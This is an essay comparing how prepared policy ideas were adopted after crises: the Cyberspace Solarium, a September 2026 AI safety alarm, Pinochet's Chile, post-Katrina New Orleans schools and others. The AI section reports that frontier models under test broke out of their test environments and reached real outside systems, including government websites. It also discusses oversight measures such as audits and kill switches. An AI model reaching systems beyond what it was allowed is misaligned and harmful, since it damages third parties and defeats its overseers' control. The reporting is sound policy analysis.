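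The Solarium Commission's solution was the most deliberate: it included some of its intended readers, members of Congress, among its authors. King, Gallagher and Langevin didn't need persuading to put its proposals into the defense bill, and other members heard about them from colleagues. This worked while those colleagues stayed in Congress. Langevin retired and Sasse resigned in January 2023, and Gallagher left in April 2024. By the 2025 count, King was the only one of the commission's four members of Congress still in office, and the commission's successor was based at a Washington think tank, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies.

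## The AI safety alarm of September 2026 and the proposals that were ready for it

In September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned about AI's risk to humanity's survival, and AI companies disclosed that models under test had broken into outside computer systems. AI safety groups had been preparing for an alarm like this for years, and several had proposals ready. By the end of the month California had two new laws on auditing AI, Congress had passed nothing, and the main federal response was a voluntary accord between President Trump and six companies.

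### The opening that followed ChatGPT

After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, politicians who had never thought much about AI wanted briefings. Groups worried about frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, pushed for binding rules while the interest lasted. Two years later, Leicht (2024) concluded in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that the window was "too small for the ambitions thrown at it." California's legislature had passed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most expensive models, but the governor vetoed it, and the fight left an organized opposition. The European Union had passed its AI Act but used up a lot of goodwill in doing so. President Biden's executive order on AI was in danger, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

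Leicht thought advocates had moved too early. They wanted rules about dangers that hadn't appeared yet, which would impose immediate costs on companies without visibly improving anyone's life. To persuade legislators, they used vivid scenarios, such as AI helping someone build a pathogen, and lost credibility when early tests found little risk of that kind. He preferred the AI safety institutes, government offices that test models, because they had met little resistance and could earn trust before the next policy window. He admitted that this advice is less persuasive to people who expect dangerous AI to arrive suddenly, without a warning shot.

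His preference for institutions has held up fairly well. Trump's officials kept the American institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In June 2026, 17 months after scrapping Biden's requirements, Trump signed an order for voluntary government review of the most capable models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, manages the reviews. Curi's *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (2026) reports that by October they had covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

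Attention rose again that summer. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which was in the same class as a model it had restricted in April because of its hacking ability. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a forum post by someone who runs a think tank, credits the release with opening "a brief window of attention" but says policymakers were still worried about the wrong risks. In late July more than 1,200 people who work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked Washington to help build a plan for slowing AI down, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

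### What was ready by August 2026

The broadest set of proposals came in April from the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposed that governments hold off on heavy regulation but spend almost any amount of money preparing to regulate. Winter and Bullock argue that AI as important as the Industrial Revolution may arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do, and that governments need years to hire experts and learn to handle sensitive information. Governments that wait for proof will therefore act too late, but detailed rules written now will probably be bad. The only downside that worries Winter and Bullock is slower innovation. They think a measure with a 95% chance of wasting its budget is still worth funding for the other 5%.

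Most of their list would cost companies very little. Developers would report their safety tests to a federal agency, which under the Biden administration's version would have meant about five companies each sending an email every few months. Outside auditors would check whether a company's safety plan was adequate and whether the company followed it. Employees could report a serious danger without losing their jobs, even if their employer had broken no law. Congress would write CAISI into law and fund it, and the government would keep a reserve of private-sector experts to call on in an emergency.

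They also wanted an agency, not Congress, to define a frontier model, because a number in a statute goes out of date. SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after its veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on another model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million.

Winter and Bullock deliberately left out new emergency powers, which had long been a central subject of AI governance research. They thought the Department of War was abusing such powers to punish Anthropic over a contract dispute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarized the essay in his newsletter in May (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 456*).

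Earlier, Clark and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield had proposed that governments license private bodies to regulate AI companies and revoke the licenses of those that did it badly. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked in Trump's White House, published a similar scheme. Both depend on a capable government office to supervise the private regulators. Several states then considered bills to set up "independent verification organizations" along these lines. In California, state senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in 2025 with support from the nonprofit Fathom. Under the version that passed, the state designates independent organizations qualified to assess AI risks. A companion bill, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register and sets rules for their independence.

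In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had a 2025 bill that would create an Energy Department program to evaluate advanced AI and fine companies that released a model without taking part. Winter and Bullock reported that Washington treated it as a messaging bill, one introduced to make a point. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran had a bill requiring a "kill switch" that a person could use to shut a system down. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, also from different parties, circulated a broad draft in June and by September were backing a comprehensive bill called the Frontier Act.

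OpenAI had also prepared a proposal, a blueprint for a federal law that it published in the same week as the Obernolte–Trahan draft. Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, describes its main mechanism as "reverse federalism," in which Congress adopts rules that states have already tried.

The most ambitious plan was *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July by the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit headed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, ended with either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Plan A is also a year-by-year story, but the *AI 2040* announcement calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction." In it, the United States and China agree to ban runaway self-improvement by AI and verify each other's compliance. Superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, then arrives in 2040 instead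 of 2030, after a decade of work on making it safe. Even so, only 8% of Americans do paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

Some early critics of the plan shared the concerns behind it. One commenter on the announcement argued that controlling large data centers wouldn't be enough, because someone might publish a method efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another, who had worked on the project, preferred restricting the supply of chips, which might gain 15 to 30 years. Kokotajlo replied that the plan does aim to slow progress in methods, and that banning researchers from sharing ideas would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. In the EA Forum thread that Tremlett opened with *AI 2040* (2026), a reader said they had "always struggled to understand who these are supposed to be for."

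That reader had a point, since Plan A contained no bill for a senator to introduce. A different group of researchers had published the full text of an example treaty on superintelligence the previous November, but a treaty needs a president who wants to negotiate it. SB 813 was much more modest and was already on its way to the governor.

### From a resignation to a stalled Senate

Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in the second week of September and wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. A day later, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic reported a fourth incident in which a Claude model had reached real outside systems during a test of its hacking skills. OpenAI and Google made similar disclosures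 that month, and OpenAI's involved government websites in the United States and Australia.

These models had not been released, so proposals for testing before release did not fit the incidents well. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) argue in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that the companies' own experiments had become the danger, and that policymakers need rules for how developers run them. A law requiring a government evaluation before a product launch would not have stopped a model from attacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a badly isolated test months before the launch. The Patriot Act had the same weakness, because its best-prepared provisions had little to do with why the government missed the September 11 plot.

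On 9 September OpenAI published *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* by Lehane (2026), its head of global affairs. He asked Congress for mandatory safety rules for only the few companies building the most capable models. He said that until Congress acted, OpenAI would support state laws and work with other companies on voluntary standards, "with or without government support." He endorsed four California bills, including SB 813 and AB 1405, and acknowledged that OpenAI had previously declined to back some of them. He said the company had changed its position because of recent jumps in capability.

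Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 the same day. The legislature had already passed both, so neither Coxon's resignation nor OpenAI's endorsement led to their passage. The resignation and endorsement may have made it easier for Newsom to sign, as he had vetoed SB 1047 two years earlier and had until the end of September to decide.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the AI industry to improve its models more slowly, and promised to give outside evaluators embedded access to Anthropic's systems. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours and said he would match the commitment. Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay but made no similar promise. A week later four customers of the AI companies filed a proposed class action claiming that the slowdown broke antitrust law. On 25 September OpenAI paused training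 of its most capable models, and three days later it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, its newest model.

Also on 12 September, the head of Axios, VandeHei (2026), called in *Behind the Curtain* for a body with the power to shut down dangerous models, and for a working group to "build the (policy) playbooks before they're needed." He said he was passing on what lawmakers, White House officials and AI companies had told him privately. Several playbooks already existed, but Congress had trouble agreeing on any of them.

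Senators Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were negotiating a bill. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that the bill could appear the following week. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) explains that OpenAI supported the talks most strongly, but Anthropic, many Democrats and the safety groups feared that the result would let companies police themselves. Meanwhile, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed Senate leaders for a vote on their evaluation bill, citing the rogue agents.

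Trump wrote on 14 September that the idea of AI taking over the world was a "HOAX." Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, signaled that the House would do nothing before a recess lasting until after the November elections (Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

Twenty organizations, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, wrote to the Senate on 16 September. Kokotajlo signed separately, as did Alex Bores, the New York legislator whom an industry super-PAC had opposed. The signatories asked for binding safety standards that the government would write and enforce, compulsory independent audits, and a federal minimum that left states free to go further. They didn't ask senators to pass any particular bill.

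That day John Kennedy, a Republican senator, planned to seek unanimous consent for a kill switch that companies would control. Unanimous consent lets the Senate pass a bill in minutes, but a single objection stops it. Kennedy told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, that any broader AI bill would be impossible before the elections. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September. By the 29th, talks between Cruz and Klobuchar had stalled, and Cruz said he was "frustrated" (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

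### The accord of 29 September

Later that day the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's AI company joined Trump at the White House to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the term Trump has ordered federal agencies to use for all AI. The accord is one page long, plus a page of signatures.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies said they should monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use, watch for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent the models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should check them again. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from everyone involved and see that the company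 fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty. The text leaves open whether these measures will later be written into law. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start" when speaking to reporters, while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies remain free to decide how much oversight they get.

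### The task force and the next Congress

Trump gave a task force 120 days to work out what should follow. Its co-chair, Scott Kupor, runs the government's personnel office and used to be a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, one of the main funders of the super-PAC Leading the Future. Kupor told Curi that rigid rules would assume "a static set of knowledge" and have unintended consequences. Winter and Bullock make almost the same observation but conclude that Congress should give agencies more information, staff and flexible powers. Kupor seems happy to rely mostly on audits and company boards. He and other officials think securities law gives these force, presumably because a company that misleads its investors can end up in court. That may make companies more careful, but it protects investors first, and investors may accept a risk that falls mainly on other people.

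At its first meeting in October, the task force commissioned a report on AI risks, covering cybersecurity, biology and loss of control. It also asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to set up incident reporting (Hashim and Irwin 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). Curi lists Michael among the officials most wary of new regulation.

Congress had little time left to pass anything. Cruz had said in September that his committee could take up a bill only between the November elections and the end of the session, and Kennedy had thought even this was unlikely to work. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire, and supporters will have to reintroduce it. Lieu had privately proposed that Democratic leaders create a bipartisan select committee on AI if their party won the House. The new Congress will convene a few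 weeks before the task force's 120 days run out, around when Leicht expected legislators to be most ready to act.

### Where the adopted measures came from

The measures that governments and companies adopted after the alarm all have precedents, but a precedent doesn't show that anybody used it.

| Measure | Earlier versions | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
| State-approved assessors in California | Hadfield and Clark's private regulators, Ball's scheme, bills in other states | Good, since the bills developed from this idea |
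| Outside auditors in the accord | Winter and Bullock, OpenAI's June blueprint, state bills | None shown |
| Internal teams and board committees | Ordinary rules for company accounts | None shown, but a close match |
| Embedded evaluators | Independent groups that test companies' models, which Winter and Bullock wanted governments to subsidize | Plausible, since the groups already existed |
| Regular meetings on standards | OpenAI's statement of 9 September, an industry forum from 2023 | Plausible, since OpenAI signed the accord |
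| Incident reporting | Winter and Bullock, OpenAI's blueprint | None shown |

The accord resembles the way American public companies handle their accounts more than it resembles any AI safety proposal. Under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, managers must maintain financial controls, an outside auditor checks those controls at larger companies, and an independent board committee supervises the auditor. Companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange also need an internal audit team. An executive or securities lawyer could have based the accord's four layers on these familiar rules and added a line about hacking because of that summer's incidents.

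However, Jonas Schuett, a safety researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, had proposed much the same structure years earlier. He argued in 2022 that AI companies should copy the "three lines of defense" that banks use, and in 2023 that they needed internal audit teams. No public account seems to connect his papers with the accord. His ideas may have reached the drafters through company safety staff, but it is equally possible that he and the drafters both borrowed from finance.

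The history of the embedded evaluators that Amodei promised in his essay is easier to follow. Safety groups had not needed to supply a text, because they had already built organizations that could do the work. METR and Apollo Research, two independent groups that test models for dangerous abilities, had been working with AI companies for years, and Winter and Bullock had asked governments to fund more groups like these. Without such groups, Amodei could have made the same promise in September, but hardly any evaluators would have been available to carry it out.

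A self-regulatory body is still only a possibility. Lehane wrote on 9 September that OpenAI wanted to build voluntary standards outside government, and 20 days later OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a document in which the companies agreed to meet and set such standards. But companies had already formed a safety body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023, and any of the signatories could have suggested further work of that kind.

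Winter and Bullock had proposed legal protection, or at least official guidance, so that sharing safety information through such a forum would not count as an antitrust violation. Nobody had acted on the proposal when customers filed the class action. It would not have covered an agreement to slow down, which is the customers' main complaint, but it would have removed some of the legal doubt about the companies' regular meetings.

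Almost everything that safety groups wanted to make compulsory is missing from the accord. It doesn't require companies to meet government standards or give anyone the power to stop a dangerous model. It doesn't protect employees like Coxon who speak out, although Senator Chuck Grassley had a bipartisan bill on that subject before Congress. The signatories didn't promise to slow development, even though two of them had done so that month. Plan A would have required Trump to negotiate with China, and he had been citing China's refusal to slow down as a reason to press ahead.

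### Whether the preparation paid off

California is the best evidence that preparation mattered. Supporters of independent assessment had spent more than a year turning a paper about private regulators into a bill that could pass, so it was ready to sign the week of the alarm. The evaluators' organizations also existed before Amodei promised to let outsiders in. Preparation may also have influenced what powerful people treated as normal. Two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, Trump signed a page saying that companies should monitor their models' alignment and submit to outside audits. He probably wouldn't have known or cared where the idea of outside audits came from, but his guests already accepted it after years of state bills and company blueprints.

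A skeptic can explain most of this without crediting the safety groups. The legislature had passed SB 813 before the alarm, so the crisis the groups had been waiting for contributed little to it. The accord contains what six companies were willing to sign, and OpenAI had voluntarily asked for independent assessment in June. Hacking incidents would have embarrassed the White House into some response anyway, and executives and their lawyers were already familiar with audits.

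The skeptic is probably right about the federal response. The accord might have looked about the same if the groups had written nothing since 2022. Winter and Bullock had expected their list to be more realistic than a treaty or a ban because it cost the industry so little. Congress didn't pass their list either, which suggests the cost to companies was not the main obstacle. In Kingdon's terms, the problem was obvious and the policies were ready, but the politics stream was missing because the president and the Speaker of the House did not want a law. The IEA had faced the same difficulty under Heath.

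The groups' proposals also had a rival, a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers and that *Politico* published on 16 October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the Frontier Act and argued that it could make it harder to prevent the release of a dangerous model than it is under existing law. He also feared that passing it would use up the chance to legislate and block anything stronger for years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that safety advocates were furious and that within four days Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

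The advocates could respond that quickly because they could compare the draft with the Frontier Act and knew the subject well enough to find the weak clauses. Their preparation helped them defend against the draft, much as Mike Perry had advised the technology industry to prepare against bad laws. But it was Anthropic that gave senators a bill, and its critics learned what was in it from a newspaper.

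## Chile, the shock doctrine and the legitimacy of using a crisis

Critics of Friedman's strategy usually start with Chile, because the crisis there was a coup, and the government that adopted the prepared ideas imprisoned and tortured tens of thousands of people. The military rulers received the economic plan in September 1973, but the public could not read it until 1992.

### The plan called the brick

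In 1956 the Catholic University in Santiago agreed to send economics students to the University of Chicago. The American government brokered the agreement to counter Marxist influence. The graduates, who became known as the Chicago Boys, went home to teach. Friedman was the most famous of their professors, but Arnold Harberger knew Chile far better.

The economists wrote their first plan for an election. Sergio de Castro, later finance minister under General Augusto Pinochet, tells the story in his preface (*Prólogo*) to the edition that CEP, a Santiago think tank, published in 1992. In 1969 a group of the economists drew up a programme for Jorge Alessandri, the conservative candidate for president, to free prices, open the country to trade, create a new pension system and protect property rights. The businessmen running Alessandri's campaign said they agreed but wanted to go much more slowly,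 which the economists thought would make the reforms collapse. Alessandri told them the disagreement was about words. De Castro never found out how much of the programme Alessandri had accepted, and in September 1970 Alessandri narrowly lost to the socialist Salvador Allende.

Allende's government nationalized much of industry, raised public spending and controlled prices. According to figures from Libertad y Progreso (2011), the economy grew by 8% in 1971 and real wages rose by 23%. By 1973 inflation was above 600% and real wages had fallen by more than a third in a year. The Nixon administration did what it could to make the economy worse, but The New Republic, which is critical of the regime that followed, judges that the basic problems were internal.

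The economists started again, and from March 1973 they met about one evening a week. Their document was so heavy that people called it *El Ladrillo*, the brick. On the day of the coup, 11 September, the chapters on public works, housing and mining were still first drafts, and one was in the typewriter. De Castro says that only one member of the group had been in touch with the navy's commanders, and that the others were astonished to learn that the junta had their work. Bunk, an American history site, reports that the next morning the 189-page document was on the desk of every major figure in the new government.

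De Castro had good reasons to play down the group's part in the coup. The unfinished chapters are weak evidence for his account, since people working to a known date would probably have finished them. The Chilean economist Sebastian Edwards, who worked in Allende's price-control office as a student, points out in his history *The Chile Project* (2023) that a good number of the authors were centrist Christian Democrats who thought they were advising a future elected government (reviewed in American Affairs, *What's the Matter with Chile?*). But a tank regiment had tried to overthrow Allende that June, so people in Santiago had good reason to think another attempt was likely.

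### Adoption in 1975

The plan was on every desk, but the officers did not adopt it at first. They leaned towards protection and controls, gave senior posts to traditional industrialists and kept the Chicago Boys as advisers. They tried to bring inflation down gradually, and it was still 369% at the end of 1974. Edwards and Montes (2022) argue in *Milton Friedman in Chile* that the economists gained influence because this gradual approach failed and because their proposals fitted together.

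Friedman arrived in March 1975 as the guest of a private foundation and met Pinochet for about 45 minutes. Edwards explains Friedman's arithmetic in *Milton Friedman's 1975 Visit and the Shock Treatment*. The government was printing money to cover a deficit of about 10% of national income. Inflation works like a tax on the money people hold, and Chileans held money worth only about 3% of national income. Raising 10% of national income from a base of 3% takes a tax rate of 10 ÷ 3, or about 330% a year, and actual inflation was almost 350%. Friedman recommended cutting every item in the budget by 25%. He had not read the brick, though he recommended much of what was in it. When he repeated his advice to several hundred business people, many were alarmed, and one predicted an "earthquake" of unemployment.

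On 24 April the finance minister, Jorge Cauas, a Christian Democrat and not one of the Chicago Boys, announced deep cuts in spending and money creation. Over the next few years the government opened the economy to imports and sold most of the banks and more than 500 state companies. Edwards thinks Friedman's visit was decisive in persuading Pinochet.

The economists also had an enemy inside the regime, the secret police chief Manuel Contreras. In August 1976 Orlando Letelier, who had been a minister under Allende, argued in *The Nation* that the economic programme and the repression depended on each other. The next month Contreras's agents murdered him with a car bomb in Washington. The outcry weakened Contreras and so strengthened the economists.

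### The crash of 1982 and the recovery

Friedman had told Pinochet that the worst would last for months. Output fell by about 13% in 1975 and unemployment stayed high for years. Growth returned and was almost 10% in 1977, when inflation was down to 84%.

In June 1979 the government fixed the peso at 39 to the dollar, hoping to pull inflation down to the American rate. Chilean prices kept rising faster than prices abroad, so imports became cheap and exporters struggled. The country borrowed abroad to cover the resulting external deficit, which reached nearly 10% of national income in 1982. The government devalued that June. A firm that had borrowed $1 million when the dollar was worth 39 pesos would see its debt grow from 39 million pesos to 60 million if the dollar rose to 60 pesos, while its customers still paid in pesos. Edwards's *Discussion of the History of Chile* recounts that many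 firms and families with dollar debts went bankrupt, output fell by almost 15% and unemployment passed 25%.

Critics on the left blame deregulated banks, while Edwards mostly blames the fixed exchange rate, which went against what Friedman had taught since the 1950s. Either explanation reflects badly on Friedman. In 1975 he had told the business audience that financial markets should be "fully free", and when he returned in November 1981, the strains were already visible but he avoided criticizing the fixed rate.

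De Castro lost his job, the government took over several large banks, and more pragmatic officials kept the market model but modified it. The economy grew by an average of almost 7% a year from 1984 to 1989, but average wages were still lower in 1989 than in 1970. After Chile returned to democracy in 1990, center-left governments kept the open economy and added social programmes. The share of people below the World Bank's poverty line fell from 24% in 1989 to 5% in 2016. Chile, Ecuador and Costa Rica had almost the same income per head in the early 1980s, but by 2017 Chile's was more than twice Ecuador's and over 40% higher than Costa Rica's.

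Two studies have tried to measure what the regime and its reforms contributed by comparing Chile with a "synthetic Chile", a weighted average of other countries whose incomes tracked Chile's before the comparison starts. Escalante (2022), in *The Influence of Pinochet on the Chilean Miracle*, starts the comparison in 1973 and builds the average almost entirely from Panama and Uruguay. The real Chile stayed poorer than the synthetic one for about fifteen years and overtook it only in 1988. The Archbridge Institute, which favors free markets, summarizes a 2026 study that starts the comparison in 1982 and finds Chile 30% richer than the synthetic one by 1992 and 41% richer by 2019.

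The starting dates explain much of the disagreement. Escalante's method attributes the damage from Allende's last year to Pinochet. The Archbridge brief attributes Chile's 17% shortfall before 1982 to central planning, even though the government had applied Friedman's shock treatment and sold nearly all its companies by 1978. Still, neither study attributes the growth to the dictatorship itself.

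### Naomi Klein's argument

The Canadian journalist Naomi Klein put Chile near the start of *The Shock Doctrine* (2007). The strongest version of her argument, which doesn't depend on a conspiracy, is that voters with a clear choice will often refuse cuts and privatization, because these hurt many people at once and promise benefits later. After a coup, a war or a flood, people are looking for relatives or food, and unions and parties can't organize. A small group with a finished plan can then do in weeks what it could not have done in ten years of elections. By the time everyone else recovers, the government has sold state companies and dismissed staff, and reversing this would be another upheaval.

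Chile is good evidence for this. Pinochet closed Congress, banned political parties and censored the press. In 1992 one of his former ministers said that the economic plan "could be so revolutionary because we had a very authoritarian regime", The New Republic reports. Edwards, who defends much of the model, also doubts that an elected government could have carried it through.

In *The Klein Doctrine*, which the libertarian Cato Institute published in May 2008, Norberg first disputes Klein's reading of Friedman. Klein treats the passage about crises as a strategy for catching people off guard. Norberg points out that Friedman's examples were the failures of communism and the stagflation of the 1970s, when people could see that the old policies weren't working. Friedman used "tyranny of the status quo" to mean politicians, officials and interest groups who protect one another at the voters'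 expense, whereas Klein takes him to mean the voters themselves. She also quotes him as saying that a sudden programme would cause reactions that "facilitate the adjustment", but in the full sentence he wanted the government to announce everything in detail, because a well-informed public would adjust faster.

Friedman published the passage nine years after the coup. American Affairs and Pluralistic both wrongly date it to 1972, which makes it look like a plan for the coup.

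Norberg is right about these quotations, but they do little to defend Friedman on Chile, because a government can announce its plan in great detail and still jail anyone who argues with it. Norberg also insists that Friedman was never Pinochet's adviser, since he took no money from the regime, turned down two honorary degrees and gave similar advice to communist governments. It is true that the regime didn't employ him, but he recommended a policy to Pinochet in person and again by letter, and within weeks the government adopted a very similar one.

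Norberg's best argument is that democracies such as Ireland, Iceland, Estonia, Australia and the United States liberalized their economies, and voters re-elected reforming governments. So market reform doesn't require violence. Violent regimes also often don't pursue it. Klein counts the Argentine junta of 1976 to 1983 as a Chicago School government too, but on a free-market institute's index of economic freedom, which runs from 1 to 10, Argentina moved only from 3.25 to 3.86 between 1975 and 1985, while peaceful Sweden went from 5.62 to 6.63.

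Some of Klein's claims still hold. The dictatorship did let the Chicago Boys go further and faster. The clearest sign is that Pinochet brought in both school vouchers and private pensions within a few years, while Thatcher's ministers dropped vouchers because they saw no votes in them. Klein is also right that people with a plan can use a crisis to pass measures that have little to do with it. Her claim that unemployment rose tenfold is exaggerated, since it was between 3% and 5% under Allende and a little over 25% at its worst, but the damage was still severe.

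There isn't good evidence for Klein's suggestion that the generals launched the coup to help the economists. If they had, the economists probably wouldn't have needed 19 months to win the argument.

### New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina

Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005, and almost everyone had to leave for about three months. That December, Friedman wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that the ruined schools and scattered children were a tragedy and "also an opportunity". He wanted vouchers, but Louisiana instead turned nearly every public school in the city into a charter school, which is publicly funded but independently run.

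Louisiana officials already had most of the tools for the New Orleans school reforms when Katrina hit. *The New Orleans Post-Katrina School Reforms* (Harris and Carroll, 2025), which summarizes some twenty years of research, traces three of them to before the storm: state ratings based on tests, a 1995 charter law, and a state district, created in 2004, that could take over failing schools and had taken over five in the city. In autumn 2005, the legislature made New Orleans schools eligible for takeover if they scored below the state average, where years of failure had previously been required. The new rule covered all but 13 schools.

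The New Orleans school reforms after Hurricane Katrina had good results. Test scores rose by 11 to 16 percentiles compared with similar students elsewhere in Louisiana, enough to move a middle-ranked student past 11 to 16 of every 100 students in the state. High school graduation rose by 3 to 9 percentage points and college graduation by 3 to 5. Researchers used students in similar districts, some also hit by the storm, to separate the effect of the reforms from other changes in the state. Harris and Larsen (2016), in *The effects of the New Orleans post-Katrina school reforms*, could not rule out that schools facing closure over low scores had inflated the results. Inflation is less likely to explain the whole gain because college graduation also rose, which Harris and Larsen (2023) confirmed in *Taken by Storm*.

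Spending also went up by 13%, which probably helped, although spending on teaching fell and most of the extra money went to administration. Progress stopped around 2015. Schools expelled far more students in the first few years, and fewer schools offered classes for four-year-olds.

A separate complaint concerns consent. Harris and Carroll say that officials made the decisions quickly and "without much community input", while the city's leaders and residents were spread across the country. Every teacher lost their job, and the state treated them as unqualified without evaluating them individually. The share of the city's teachers who were Black fell from 71% in 2005 to 49% in 2014. Norberg accused Klein of exaggerating, because in September 2007 the school board still ran 47 schools and there were only 44 charters. Klein proved closer to the truth, since by the end of 2018 the board had voted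 to hand over the last school it ran.

Better test scores in New Orleans don't answer the complaint that the families who bore the risk of the school reforms couldn't attend the meetings. In 2005 nobody knew that scores would rise, and the reformers would have made the same case for a plan that was going to fail. A policy can also go through the proper process and turn out badly. The Conservatives put the poll tax in their 1987 manifesto, won the election and passed it through Parliament, and it was a disaster.

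### How to judge whether using a crisis was fair

**The plan was public beforehand.** People can criticize a published plan before anyone is desperate, and the people who wrote it can't pretend that the emergency forced it on them. The brick fails this test badly. New Orleans does only partly better. The charter law dated from 1995 and the state takeover district from 2004, but in the autumn after the storm the legislature passed the rule that put nearly all the schools under state control. Publishing a plan doesn't mean that people have agreed to it, as Trump's disavowal of Project 2025 showed. It can also hurt the group that does it, as Heritage found, so any group that publishes voluntarily deserves some credit.

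**The remedy should fit the crisis.** In Chile, inflation was 350% and the government was financing its deficit with new money, so cutting the deficit fit the crisis. The private pensions introduced five years later did not. One test is whether the measure would have prevented the disaster or would make the next one less harmful, though a determined advocate can connect almost anything to a disaster. In New Orleans, the storm destroyed buildings and emptied the city, but it didn't cause the schools' low test scores. The reformers could answer that they had to reopen the schools somehow and had no reason to rebuild ones that had been failing.

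## What the cases share and whether prepared ideas caused the change

The cases are less alike than admirers of Friedman's strategy suggest. In the table, incubation is the time between the first worked-out version of an idea and its adoption. The table includes a failure, British school vouchers, because listing only successes would make the strategy look better than it is.

| Case | Incubation | Event | Who carried it into government | What governments adopted | What lasted |
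|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British exchange controls | 24 years | Stagflation, then the 1979 election | Geoffrey Howe | Abolition | Everything |
| British school vouchers | Decades | The same | Keith Joseph | Nothing | Nothing |
| Chile's market reforms | 6 years | The 1973 coup, then failed gradualism | The authors, as officials | Open trade, privatization, private pensions | Elected governments kept the open economy |
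| Heritage's first manual | 1 year | The 1980 election | Authors who took government jobs | Nearly half its advice in the first year, by Feulner's count | Mixed |
| Patriot Act | Up to 6 years | The September 11 attacks | Justice Department lawyers | Wider surveillance powers | Most are permanent, some lapsed in 2020 |
| New Orleans schools | 10 years | Hurricane Katrina | State officials | State takeover of most schools | Nearly all were charter schools ten years later |
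| Bank rescue | 6 months | The fall of Lehman Brothers | Paulson's own staff | A $700 billion fund | Buying powers ended in 2010 |
| Consumer bureau | 3 years | The 2008 crisis | Elizabeth Warren, Michael Barr | An agency that can't approve loans in advance | Open, with a much smaller maximum budget |
| Cyberspace Solarium report | Under 1 year | The annual defense bill | Members of Congress who helped write it | About 25 recommendations at first | Slipping since 2024 |
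| Larger child tax credit | 18 years | The pandemic | Democrats in Congress | Monthly payments | Expired after one year |
| Project 2025 | Under 3 years | The 2024 election | Russell Vought and other contributors | Over half its domestic executive actions, at least in part | Too early to tell |
| California's AI assessors | Over a year as a bill | None, since it passed before the alarm | State senator Jerry McNerney | State-approved independent assessors | Too early to tell |

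Almost every proposal that governments adopted had a supporter in or close to office before the window opened. Howe knew the IEA's arguments, Vought wrote part of the book he later carried out, and Swagel and Kashkari already worked at the Treasury. A movement can put people in office quickly. Several contributors to a 2019 issue of *Democracy* that the Hewlett Foundation supported had jobs under Biden within two years. But a commentator on Econlib, a free-market website, points out that the Mont Pelerin Society waited more than 30 years for friendly politicians and that its great theorists never took government posts. A supporter in office is also not enough. Joseph ran the education department and wanted vouchers, but he still gave up.

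Long preparation didn't make policies last. The expanded child tax credit followed eighteen years of bills and lasted one year, while the consumer bureau took three years and is still open. Policies survived when the next government had its own reasons to keep them.

Heritage prepared for an election and Paulson for a crisis, but Britain had both. The crisis changed Joseph's mind and the election put him back in government, which is probably why Britain is cited so often. Because both happened, it is hard to tell which caused the policy change.

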